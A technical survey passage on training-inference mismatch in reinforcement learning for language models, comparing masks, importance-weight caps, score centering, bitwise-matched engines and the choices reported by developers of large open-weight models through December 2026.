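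Stale data caused this failure, and the update included centering as well as a mask, so the failure doesn't prove that a mask on engine mismatch can hide a collapse in the same way. The runs by Yu and colleagues with a fixed cap of 1.13 are closer evidence, since they had high training rewards but very poor test results under real engine mismatch, but they capped tokens instead of masking them. A direct test would train the same model with a mismatch mask and with a matched engine, then compare both on new responses to held-out problems.

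## Autumn 2026: correcting or removing the mismatch instead of masking

A mask removes tokens or responses after the engines have assigned them different probabilities. By autumn 2026 researchers had two serious alternatives. They could calculate the bias that this mismatch causes and subtract it from the update, or they could rewrite the software until the engines' probabilities matched. The second approach began a year earlier with attempts to reduce the mismatch.

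### Narrowing the gap: October and November 2025

The simplest attempt changed the number format. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* recommended running both engines in FP16, which keeps eleven significant binary digits where BF16 keeps eight. In FP16, adding 1 to 256 gives 257, and rounding loses the added 1 only from 2,048 upwards. But FP16 has a narrower range. It overflows above 65,504 and rounds numbers below about 0.00000003 to zero, so the trainer has to multiply the loss by a large constant to preserve small gradients, then divide the gradients by the same constant. As described earlier, FP16 did not prevent the collapse in *Beyond Precision* and barely improved accuracy in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

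Mixture-of-experts models have a larger source of error, because a rounding error can switch which experts process a token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* addressed this by replaying the sampler's choices. The inference engine records which experts it used for each token at each layer, and the training engine sends the token through the same ones. The training engine still calculates how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router continues to learn. The records take only 384 bytes per token for a model that picks eight of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, or about 4 megabytes for a response of 10,000 tokens. Replay prevents the switches but doesn't remove the rounding errors themselves. Zheng and colleagues found that it also helps with stale data.

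In November 2025, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* described an open-source run in which the KL divergence between vLLM and the training engine, TorchTitan, was exactly zero. Engineers checked every GPU routine that the model uses to compute probabilities, imported vLLM's versions into TorchTitan, and wrote matching code for the gradients. Over 100 steps on grade-school problems, Qwen3-1.7B reached a higher reward than it did with unmatched routines. But the matched run was 2.4 times slower, and each engine still had its own copy of the model code, so a small edit to either copy could have broken the match.

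### How a small error builds up

Marek and Ryabinin, who published score centering in September 2026, start from the average score of a sampled token, which is no longer zero once the sampler's distribution $q$ differs from the training engine's distribution $p$:

$$\bar s=\sum_v q(v)\,\nabla\log p(v)=\sum_v\big(q(v)-p(v)\big)\,\nabla\log p(v)$$

The second form holds because the average under $p$ is still zero. At a given prefix, the expected update then splits into two parts:

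$$\mathbb{E}_q[A\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[A]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(A,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Only the covariance depends on which token led to which reward. The drift is an ordinary supervised learning step with the sampler as the teacher. It moves the training engine's probabilities towards the sampler's where the expected advantage is positive, and away from them where it is negative.

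Imitating a fixed teacher does little harm, because the drift vanishes once the student matches it. But in reinforcement learning the trainer keeps copying its new weights to the sampler, so the teacher moves too. Suppose there are two candidate tokens, and the training engine gives one of them a probability of 0.50. With the same weights, the sampler's log-odds for that token are always 0.2 higher, so the sampler gives it a probability of 0.55. Every response has an advantage of +1, so there is nothing to learn. With a fixed sampler, the token's probability in the training engine would rise to 0.55 and stop. If the sampler receives the new weights after every update, its log-odds stay 0.2 higher, and with steps of size 1 on the logits, the token's probability passes 0.9 after about 35 updates.

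Marek and Ryabinin tested this account by adding a small, fixed error to the sampler's weights and training Qwen3-1.7B on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. When the sampler never received new weights, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When the sampler did receive new weights, rewards of 1 and 0 were the least stable of the three schemes tried, and rewards centred on the group average were the most stable. A moving teacher would produce this reversal. The drift always points towards the sampler if no reward is negative, and centring the rewards cancels part of that drift.

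Score centering removes the drift by replacing each score $s$ with $s-\bar s$, which leaves only the covariance in the expected update. An exact importance weight of $p/q$ also removes the drift, but it depends on the sampled token and can be very large for a rare one. The correction $\bar s$ depends only on the prefix, so no single sampled token can make it large.

The two corrections also combine. With a weight $w(v)$ for each token, which may be a cap or a mask, the trainer subtracts the average of the weighted scores:

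$$A\Big(w(y_t)\,s_t-\sum_v q(v)\,w(v)\,\nabla\log p(v)\Big)$$

The sum is zero when the weight is the exact ratio, so there is nothing to subtract. With a mask, the subtraction removes the offset that pushed probability towards the surviving token in the earlier two-token example. A trainer can therefore keep a mask to reduce noise and cancel the drift it causes, but the subtraction does not recover the learning signal in the masked tokens.

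Calculating $\bar s$ exactly would require the sampler's full distribution at every position, about 20 terabytes for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens with Qwen3. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens, the set $H$, and fill in the rest with the training engine's own probabilities, rescaled to the right total. If $\kappa$ is the sampler's leftover probability divided by the training engine's, the correction reduces to

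$$\bar s\approx\sum_{v\in H}\big(q(v)-\kappa\,p(v)\big)\,\nabla\log p(v)$$

Even 32 tokens worked as well as the full vocabulary in their tests. Runs with 128 tokens took less than 1% longer than the baselines, but this was with their own sampler, and they did not measure the overhead in vLLM.

### Strong under quantisation, weaker on stale data

To compare methods within short runs, Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch deliberately severe. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems for 800 steps while storing the sampler's numbers with fewer and fewer bits:

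- With an eight-bit floating-point sampler, even the uncorrected policy gradient was stable and reached 58% training accuracy, about the same as the corrected runs.
- With a four-bit cache, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps and a run with masked importance weights collapsed late. Score centering reached 52%, and truncated importance sampling (TIS) reached 51%.
- With an eight-bit integer sampler and a four-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30% and TIS 12%. Every other method ended below 5%.

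The result in the last setting supports drift as the cause of collapse, because centering changes nothing else about the update. But that setting is the least realistic of the three, and TIS did just as well in the milder ones. Marek and Ryabinin argue that a mild mismatch takes more steps to accumulate the same drift, so a short run with a severe mismatch can substitute for a long run with a mild one. In their runs on a smaller model with artificial noise, the DPPO mask failed at about steps 160, 80 and 20 as they increased the noise, which fits this argument. No one has yet shown that the substitution holds over thousands of steps.

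The methods ranked differently on stale data. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, centering alone did worse than centering combined with TIS or a mask. PPO and DAPO did not collapse on stale data, but they did under quantisation. Centering removes the drift, but the remaining covariance is still averaged over the sampler's distribution. This has little effect when the sampler differs from the policy only by rounding, but a considerable one once the policy has been updated.

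### Numerical error stays put, policy lag grows

Li and colleagues explained the difference in October by separating the two sources of mismatch. They evaluate each sampled token a third time, with the training engine but at the sampler's old weights, which gives a probability $p_{\text{old}}$. The total gap then splits exactly:

$$\log\frac{p}{q}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

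The second term, the logarithm of the mismatch ratio, stayed nearly constant in the measurements described earlier. The lag, summed over a response, grew in magnitude by about 0.7 nats per step.

With a quantised sampler, the discrepancy over a long response was 8.9 nats, so the engines' probabilities for the whole text differed by a factor of about 7,300. Yet after centering, the update was no further from the on-policy update than two independent on-policy updates were from each other. A sequence mask based on the product of token ratios would discard such responses, although they did no measurable harm here.

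Lag behaves differently because training produces it. Let $\Delta$ be the total change in the weights since the sampler last received them, $g$ the true gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. The bias that a correction leaves behind is roughly proportional to $\Delta$, so one can write it as $-M\Delta$ for some matrix $M$. Each step then gives

$$\Delta_{k+1}\approx(I-\eta M)\,\Delta_k+\eta\,g_k$$

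The existing error compounds in any direction where $M$ has a negative eigenvalue. If it grows by 5% per step, it becomes about 23 times as large after 64 steps. Copying the weights to the sampler resets $\Delta$ to zero.

Score centering contributes to this loop because it leaves every token's weight at 1. Suppose an update has already made a token in a failed response half as likely. Centering keeps pushing the token's probability down at full strength, while importance sampling halves the token's weight. In the runs with a stale sampler, tokens with negative advantages had a larger average lag under centering, at −0.66 nats at step 20 compared with −0.37 for tokens with positive advantages. Under importance sampling, the two groups were about equal.

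The table gives accuracy on held-out Countdown problems after 40 steps with Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over three runs. The model started at 8.2%, and training on fresh data from a BF16 sampler raised its accuracy to 46.5%. Importance weights are capped at 2.

| Correction | Quantised sampler | Stale sampler | Quantised and stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| PPO clipping | 26.2 | 0.0 | Not run |
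| Importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

Centering alone solves the problem when the sampler is quantised. When the sampler is stale, centering does worse than importance sampling, and even the two together recover only about 60% of the gain from on-policy training. The exact scores are noisy because the test used only 64 problems. For example, importance sampling and centering each scored about six points higher when Li and colleagues also quantised the stale sampler, though adding a second fault is unlikely to have helped. Distance from models trained on fresh data is a more reliable measure. Compared with the normal distance between two models trained on fresh data, it was 31.7 times as large under centering, 4.5 times under importance sampling and 2.1 times with both.

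The split also explains why PPO worked with stale data in Marek and Ryabinin's experiments and failed completely here. Marek and Ryabinin computed the clipped ratio relative to the sampler's probabilities, so it included the lag. Li and colleagues computed it relative to the training engine's probabilities just before each batch, which left the lag out, and clipping then did no better than no clipping. A mask meant to limit the effect of stale data needs a ratio measured from the weights that generated the text.

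### When importance weights stop working

Importance sampling removes the loop only while its weights remain usable, which Li and colleagues judge by the effective sample size. Because the weights $\rho$ average 1, it can be written in terms of their variance:

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)}$$

It falls to one half when the variance reaches 1, which means the weights typically differ from their average by as much as the average itself. Beyond that point, a few tokens with large weights dominate the update unless the weights are capped. But capping strips those tokens of much of the weight that was correcting the bias, so the feedback loop resumes.

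If the lag followed a bell curve with mean $\mu$, its variance would have to be $-2\mu$ for the weights to average 1, and the effective sample size would be $e^{2\mu}$. The effective sample size would then fall to one half at an average lag of −0.35 nats per token. In the Qwen3-1.7B runs, it fell to one half at only −0.15 nats, at step 11 instead of the predicted step 14, because the lag was concentrated in a few tokens. By step 30, the model's distance from on-policy training had reached 152 times the normal level.

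The threshold of one half is based on the observation that this model began to diverge from on-policy training at the step where the effective sample size crossed it. In the formula, the variance increases smoothly through one half, with no sudden change there, and a different learning rate or cap could shift the point of failure.

Li and colleagues combine these findings in a method called the discrepancy–lag correction (DLC). It clips the ratio $p/p_{\text{old}}$ as PPO does, subtracts the sampler's average of the clipped scores, and copies the weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size drops below one half. On Qwen3-0.6B with a stale sampler, it scored 31.7%, no better than importance sampling with centering. It had an advantage on the larger model, where copying the weights prevented the collapses described earlier. The method needs an extra pass through the old weights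 at every step. Guan and colleagues found that storing old weights can require a lot of resources in asynchronous training.

### A penalty that pulls the policy back

Other researchers limited the lag with a KL penalty. In October, *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) added one to token-level importance sampling. In November, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) added one to centering in *Regularized Score Centering*. They point out that a token's advantage depends on how the response continues. If an agent opens the right page but the old policy then usually clicks the wrong button, opening the page looks worthless, even if the current policy would click correctly. Neither centering nor a token weight can correct for this, because the sampled continuation came from the old policy.

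Their method, RSC, penalises the KL divergence from the current policy to the sampling policy. With $\rho$ for the ratio of current to sampling probability, $w$ for an optional capped weight and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, a token's update is

$$A\big(w\,s-\mathbb{E}_q[w\,s]\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\rho\log\rho\;s\big]$$

Unlike a mask, the penalty pushes a token's ratio back toward 1 after it has drifted. It lowers the probability of a token at a ratio of 2 with a factor of $1.39\beta$ and raises that of a token at 0.5 with a factor of $0.35\beta$. At a ratio of 0.0001, the factor is only about $0.0009\beta$, so the penalty has to act well before a token becomes almost impossible.

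Bai and colleagues tested RSC with TIS on six tasks in which a model acts over many turns, including online shopping, games and software engineering, and it had the highest final score on all six. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, it scored 14.3% higher than centering with or without TIS. On the instruction-following game BabyAI, it scored 9.9 times as high as the best baseline, importance sampling with PPO-style clipping. If that score is a success rate, the baseline succeeded at most about a tenth of the time, so the ratio mostly reflects how badly the baselines did. Centering without the penalty performed worse on Countdown and mathematics as the sampler's weights grew older, in line with Li and colleagues' results.

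### REINFORCE Zero: exact weights and no mask

If rounding errors and lag need different treatment, a trainer can eliminate the rounding errors in software and leave only the lag for the algorithm to handle. REINFORCE Zero, from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact, does this by matching the two engines bit for bit. It then multiplies each token's term by the full ratio of current to sampling probability, without capping the ratio or rejecting any tokens or responses.

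Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, report that the method trained stably for 20,000 updates. The mathematics runs used data two or eight updates old, and the method also learned at a lag of 64 updates on tasks where an agent uses tools. Because generation and training ran at the same time, training steps were 2.40 times as fast as in synchronous training with the same matched routines.

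The result is surprising because uncapped importance weights had often failed before. They amplified noise in Yao and colleagues' experiments and produced the largest gradient spikes in Yu and colleagues' comparison. In both cases the weights contained numerical error, which Shen and colleagues argue explains the difference. They say lag changes smoothly from one update to the next, so exact weights can control it, while the error from unmatched routines fluctuates and persists despite the weights. A mixture-of-experts model that sends a token through different experts can produce a ratio of 50 even when the model's parameters are identical, whereas a few careful updates rarely produce a ratio that large.

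The argument rests more on the comparison of matched and unmatched routines at the same lag than on the length of the stable run. A lag of 64 is weak evidence by itself. In Li and colleagues' runs, importance weights failed at step 11 with almost no numerical error present. But they also found that halving the learning rate left the total weight change the same for a given product of learning rate and number of steps, so 64 small updates may move a policy less than 11 large ones. REINFORCE Zero therefore shows that masks are unnecessary when the engines match and the policy moves slowly enough. It doesn't overturn the evidence from Zheng, Zhao and Chen, whose unclipped runs on very stale data collapsed at a lag of 256.

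### What does a perfect match cost?

Marek and Ryabinin say that removing the mismatch completely is impractical because it would slow generation too much. The reported slowdowns vary widely and have become smaller over time.

| Work | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM with TorchTitan, November 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B | Whole run 2.4 times slower |
| IsoExec, August 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Whole step 25% longer |
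| Shen and colleagues, October 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rollout throughput 8.7% lower |
| Shen and colleagues, November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Rollout step within 10% of the fast baseline |

The last two rows cover generation only. An 8.7% drop in throughput makes generation take about 9.5% longer. If a run spends 70% of its time generating, this adds roughly 7% to its total time, provided the matched routines don't also slow the training engine.

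Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, gives the clearest account of what slows matched engines down. IsoExec requires both engines to declare every choice that affects rounding, such as the order of additions, and checks that the declarations agree. In the test on eight GPUs, generation took 31% longer and policy training 19% longer. Some architectures are harder to match, including those with linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Engines normally process these layers in parallel chunks during training but token by token during generation, and the two methods round differently. Using the token-by-token method for both made training such a layer 4.4 times slower. Jiang reduced the slowdown to 1.4 times by first calculating the summary at the start of each chunk, then running the token-by-token method on all the chunks in parallel.

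With that 25% overhead, Jiang saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps. This is weak evidence against matching, because the damage in the VeXact experiments took hundreds of steps to become severe. Jiang also cites a run by the company Fireworks with the model GLM-5.2, where the mismatch was much larger. Clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and reward collapsed around step 20, while a matched run clipped none and stayed stable. Matching is worth an overhead of 10% or even 25% when a mask would otherwise have to remove nearly half the data.

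At the other extreme, matching the two engines can mean giving up faster rollouts. By the earlier estimate, eight-bit rollouts can cut a run from 100 hours to 65, whereas a matched BF16 run with IsoExec's overhead would take 125. In Marek and Ryabinin's experiment, the eight-bit floating-point sampler did no visible harm over 800 steps, even without a correction, so the faster sampler looks like the better choice for a run of that length. In practice, Marek and Ryabinin recommend using the same eight-bit arithmetic in both engines, which would avoid much of the trade-off.

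The approach also takes engineering effort, because each combination of model, hardware and parallel layout needs its own matched routines. In August, IsoExec did not yet support Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs or sparse attention. Shen and colleagues have since packaged the procedure as instructions for an AI coding agent, and matched training and inference for Kimi K3.1 on the day of its release. On 16 November, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) described a version for Google's TPUs in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, and verified it across 64 chips. Each chip adds partial results in a fixed order, and the training engine reuses the inference engine's calculations, with separate code for the gradients.

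The Google team's method for locating errors would help anyone trying to make the two engines' probabilities match. It computes each token's probability three times: during generation, when the inference engine rereads the finished text, and in the training engine. A difference between the first two values arises within the inference engine, and a difference between the last two arises between the engines.

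Li and colleagues list other ways the data can differ from the policy even when the two engines' arithmetic matches. If the sampler draws only from the most likely tokens but reports probabilities from the full distribution, the recorded probabilities are wrong. For example, if it excludes tokens holding a tenth of the probability, a token reported at 0.30 has a true probability of 0.33. Converting a response to text and back can split it into different tokens, so the trainer should receive the original token IDs. If a batch closes before the slow responses arrive, short answers are overrepresented, even if the two engines agree exactly on every token's probability.

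## What builders of large open-weight models report up to December 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from models small enough to train many times. Developers of models with hundreds of billions of parameters may get only one full run, and they choose whatever mix of masks, caps and matched arithmetic keeps it stable. Technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, describe some of these choices.

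Developers report widely varying amounts of detail. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives the formulas for two masks. For several other models, the survey post *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* names the type of correction but not its bounds. It lists Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Super among the models whose trainers masked extreme probability ratios, and MiniMax-M2.5 and Laguna-M.1 among those whose trainers capped them. The table also includes a research method that Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested on much smaller models in November (*FlashREINFORCE*, 2026). A developer with a blank cell may still have used a measure.

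| Recipe | Unit and quantity | Bounds | Depends on sign? | Stale data | Other stabilisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, reasoning | Token: mismatch ratio | 0.5 to 2 | No | None, as training was on-policy | Deterministic attention selection, PPO clip |
| GLM-5, agents | Token: current training probability over recorded sampling probability | $1-\epsilon_\ell$ to $1+\epsilon_h$, no values given | No | Drops responses that began too many versions ago | Original token IDs, optimiser resets, removal of crashed tasks |
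| INTELLECT-3 | Probability ratio | | No | | |
| Ring-2.6-1T | Token: binary KL (KPop) or mismatch ratio (IcePop) | | No | | |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | No mask; caps the ratio | | No | Takes rollouts roughly in order of arrival | |
| DeepSeek-V4 | | | | | Arithmetic that doesn't depend on the batch |
| FlashREINFORCE | Response: average binary KL | 0.001 to 0.01 | No | Lag of about 4 or 8 updates; mask drops responses that have drifted | Uncapped token ratios, average within each response |

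DeepSeek-V3.2's mask, which drops only failed responses, is the exception to the "No" in the fourth column.

### GLM-5's two masks

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. Its developers trained it on mathematics, science and coding problems using IcePop with a band of 0.5 to 2. The same band immediately destabilised Ring-mini-2.0 in the Ling Team's test, but the GLM-5 team reports stable gains on a model 44 times as large. The right bounds evidently depend on how closely the training and inference engines agree.

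The team describes this stage as entirely on-policy. If each batch was used for only one update, PPO's clip removed no tokens and IcePop was the only active mask. There was probably a real mismatch between training and inference, because the inference engine generated rollouts in eight-bit arithmetic.

Agent tasks needed a different rule, because one response may contain tokens from several versions of the model. As in the runs by Guan and colleagues, recovering the exact old probabilities would have required storing old weights. The trainer therefore divides the token's current training probability by the one recorded during sampling, and masks the token if the ratio is outside an interval around 1. *GLM-5* reports that this was simpler and more stable than IcePop, but gives no figures for the comparison.

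Because the rule ignores the sign of the advantage, it removes high-ratio tokens from failed responses and low-ratio tokens from successful ones, both of which PPO would keep. Removing the high-ratio tokens is safer than keeping them, because PPO doesn't limit their weight. But PPO keeps the low-ratio tokens so that their probability can recover. Zhong and colleagues had poor results when they applied PPO's clip to this kind of ratio. Masking on both sides may explain why GLM-5's training went better, though no published run tests this.

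To limit stale data, the trainer records every version of the weights that contributed to a response, and drops the response if the oldest version is too far behind the current one. For example, if the limit is eight versions and the trainer has reached version 49, it drops a response that began at version 40, even if the last tokens came from version 46, but keeps a short one written entirely at version 46. The trainer is therefore most likely to drop slow responses, which in agent training may often come from the hardest tasks.

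The trainer also discards attempts where the software environment crashed, since these failures don't reflect the model's ability. If more than half of a group remains, the trainer repeats some of the remaining attempts to restore the group to its original size. For example, if five of eight attempts remain, three of them might count twice. If only four remain, the trainer drops the whole group.

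### A collapse that needed a software fix

GLM-5 uses sparse attention, in which a component called the indexer picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions and the model attends only to those. As with the choice of experts, a tiny numerical difference can change which positions are picked. The GLM-5 team reports that when it used fast selection routines that could return different results for the same input, performance fell drastically after only a few steps and entropy dropped sharply.

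Replaying the inference engine's choices, the usual remedy for experts, was impractical because it required too much storage. If each of the model's 80 layers stores its own choices as four-byte numbers, a 10,000-token response needs about 6 gigabytes, compared with about 4 megabytes in the earlier example of expert replay. The team instead switched to a slightly slower routine that always returns the same result for the same input, and froze the indexer's weights.

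*GLM-5* doesn't report whether IcePop was active in the failed runs. If it was, the mask could not compensate for the fault, plausibly because a different selection changes what the model attends to at many positions, so the damage extends beyond a few outlying tokens.

### MiniMax, DeepSeek, Kimi and Ring

MiniMax introduced CISPO, a capping method, for its M1 model, and the survey reports that it used CISPO again for M2.5. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes limiting staleness with "windowed-FIFO scheduling", a queue that keeps training close to the order in which rollouts arrive. MiniMax's post *Forge* presents this scheduling as one of several parts of the system that trained M2.5, alongside an algorithm for long agent tasks.

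MiniMax reports that its newest model, M4, is far larger, with 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active per token, and a context window of a million tokens. The company's post *Forge V2.0* (4 December 2026) describes reinforcement learning at that context length on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators.

Masking whole responses would work badly for responses of a million tokens. If each token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing a per-token limit, masking every response that contains such a token would leave only 37% of them. If the mask instead depends on an average over the response, even an extreme token would barely change that average. Masking single tokens or separate turns avoids both problems, but later text still depends on the masked part.

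DeepSeek has put more effort into matching the engines' arithmetic. According to the survey, its training system for DeepSeek-V4 uses routines that give a response the same probabilities whatever else is in the batch. One attention routine keeps each sequence within a single processing unit of the GPU, so additions always happen in the same order. A second spreads the leftover work over several units but produces bit-for-bit identical results. DeepSeek also replaced the standard library for multiplying matrices and stopped splitting long sums between units. These routines alone don't guarantee that the engines match exactly, and DeepSeek may still use the mask it used in V3.2.

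Matching between the trainer and the inference engine has to be updated as architectures change. The September report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, adds a four-bit cache to the architecture. In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, an uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps when the inference engine used a four-bit cache and the trainer did not, so a trainer would have to reproduce the cache's rounding or correct for it.

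Engineers outside Moonshot AI have built some of the relevant tools for its Kimi models. The survey cites a method that cut the time to copy Kimi K2's weights to the inference engine from 53 seconds to 7.2, so keeping rollouts current with the model's weights takes less time. Shen and colleagues have matched training and inference for Kimi K3.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD's MI355X chips and on Nvidia's. This work doesn't show how Moonshot or DeepSeek trained these models.

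Ant Group continued to rely on a mask for Ring-2.6-1T in 2026, either KPop or IcePop.

### One rollout per prompt

GRPO needs several responses to each prompt before it can calculate an advantage. On agent tasks, some responses take much longer than others, and the finished ones have to wait. FlashREINFORCE samples one response per prompt and uses the average reward of the batch as the baseline. A batch usually contains 128 different prompts.

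Its mask acts on the whole response. With $\mu$ for the probability recorded during sampling and $\pi_\theta$ for the current one, the trainer keeps a response of $T$ tokens only if

$$\frac1T\sum_t \mathrm{KL}_B(\mu_t\,\|\,\pi_{\theta,t})\le\delta$$

Each token in an accepted response then gets its uncapped importance ratio. The loss averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses. Failed responses are often longer, so pooling all tokens would give them more weight. For example, if a batch contains a success of 1,000 tokens and a failure of 3,000, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, pooling gives a total weight of −0.25 and the update mostly pushes probabilities down, whereas averaging within each response first gives a total weight of zero.

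Hu and colleagues kept a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model stable for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four, and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B for 1,450 at a lag of eight. The second run also used expert replay. They published more failed variants than most developers do:

| Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens instead of responses | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed by step 1,237; response mask stable for 2,160 |
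| Remove the mask | 1.5B reasoning model | No collapse in about 5,900 updates, but lower accuracy after 5,000 |
| Remove the mask | Qwen3-30B-A3B | No collapse in 1,000 updates; 64.0% accuracy, against 66.5% with the mask |
| Limit the geometric mean ratio to 0.999–1.001 | Earlier runs | Rejected up to 99% of the data and collapsed |
| Pool all tokens in the loss | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Truncated responses rose from 18.8% to 45.3% in about 150 updates |
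| Learn only from successes | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Model stopped using its tool; 9.8% accuracy at step 700, against 36.2% |

The two runs without a mask are the most informative, because large developers rarely publish this kind of control. On the small model, accuracy with and without the mask was similar for about 4,000 updates. Hu and colleagues highlight the final gap, 33.7% with the mask against 30.6% without, but the masked run's final score was also its best. Over the seven evaluations after update 5,000, the average gap was 1.9 points. The mask improved late learning in this run, but neither model collapsed without it.

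The token mask's collapse is weaker evidence for masking whole responses than it looks, because the two masks were not equally strict even though both used a threshold of 0.001. A token exceeds that threshold if its probability moves from 0.50 to 0.53, but a response can contain many such tokens and still pass if most of its other tokens are almost certain and barely move. The token mask therefore mainly removed tokens at uncertain positions, which include the forking tokens that Wang and colleagues found most useful. A fairer test would set the thresholds so that both masks removed the same share of tokens.

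The limit on the geometric mean failed for Hu and colleagues, although GSPO trained well with an even narrower interval. In GSPO, the training engine computes both sets of probabilities being compared. Hu and colleagues instead compare the training engine's probabilities with those recorded during sampling, so numerical disagreement and staleness can push nearly every response over the limit.

On tasks with a Python tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stopped calling the tool within about 200 steps of GRPO training. With FlashREINFORCE, the model still made 3.25 calls per task at step 600 and averaged 37.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 30.3% for GRPO. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, it succeeded in 96.5% of games with unfamiliar layouts. These gains can't be attributed to the mask alone, because the baseline and the loss changed too. Removing the mask and the importance ratios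 together cut success on those games from 77.6% to 27.6% at step 40, but nobody has tested their effects separately.

Hu and colleagues also tried a token mask that keeps only the highest-entropy tokens in failed responses. When the mask kept 20% of tokens, accuracy on mathematics stayed close to the unfiltered run's for 2,000 steps. On the Python tasks, the same setting cut tool calls to 0.03 per task, while keeping 90% raised the best score from 37.0% to 39.4%. The 80/20 result for mathematics therefore doesn't hold for failed attempts at agent tasks.

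### How far a successful run counts as evidence

GLM-5 and Ring-1T show that training with token masks can succeed at very large scale, but not that the masks were necessary. GLM-5's agent training combined its mask with an age limit, exact token IDs, optimiser resets and the removal of crashed tasks, and no published run leaves out just one of these. Developers also write reports about the models they release, so they would probably never report a mask that failed on an abandoned model.

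When new weights arrive in the middle of a response, the inference engine still holds cached values from the old weights. According to the survey, the Magistral and Nemotron-3 Super teams each tried recomputing the cache and found no benefit. Negative results like these are especially useful because they spare other developers the extra computation.

The success of these runs may also depend on keeping data fairly fresh. The survey reports training two models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, at a lag of 12 updates. Capping single tokens, capping whole responses and masking tokens as IcePop does all delayed collapse, but none prevented it. The result may not hold for a trillion-parameter model, but it suggests that GLM-5's age limit and MiniMax's queue could matter as much as how extreme ratios are handled.

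Large developers could test their masks without a second full training run. Hu and colleagues continued training from the same checkpoint with two versions of the loss for about 150 updates, and the difference was obvious. The same method could show whether a mask prevents a rapid collapse, but it would miss slower effects, such as the late gain from the mask in Hu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter run.

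### Masks and exact matching together

Developers are moving towards using both masks and methods that make training and inference match numerically. GLM-5's developers combined IcePop with a deterministic selection routine and wrote a four-bit quantisation routine that gives identical bits in training and inference. DeepSeek went from a mask in V3.2 to batch-independent arithmetic in V4. Jian Hu led the work on FlashREINFORCE and is also the first author of the REINFORCE Zero paper, which drops the mask once the training and inference engines match.

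Training data can be stale even when the generation and training engines compute identical probabilities, and agent tasks make staleness harder to avoid. The survey estimates the natural lag of an asynchronous system as the time to generate a rollout divided by the time for a training step, multiplied by the ratio of generating GPUs to training GPUs. If a rollout takes an hour, a step takes five minutes and the GPUs are split equally, the lag is 12 updates.
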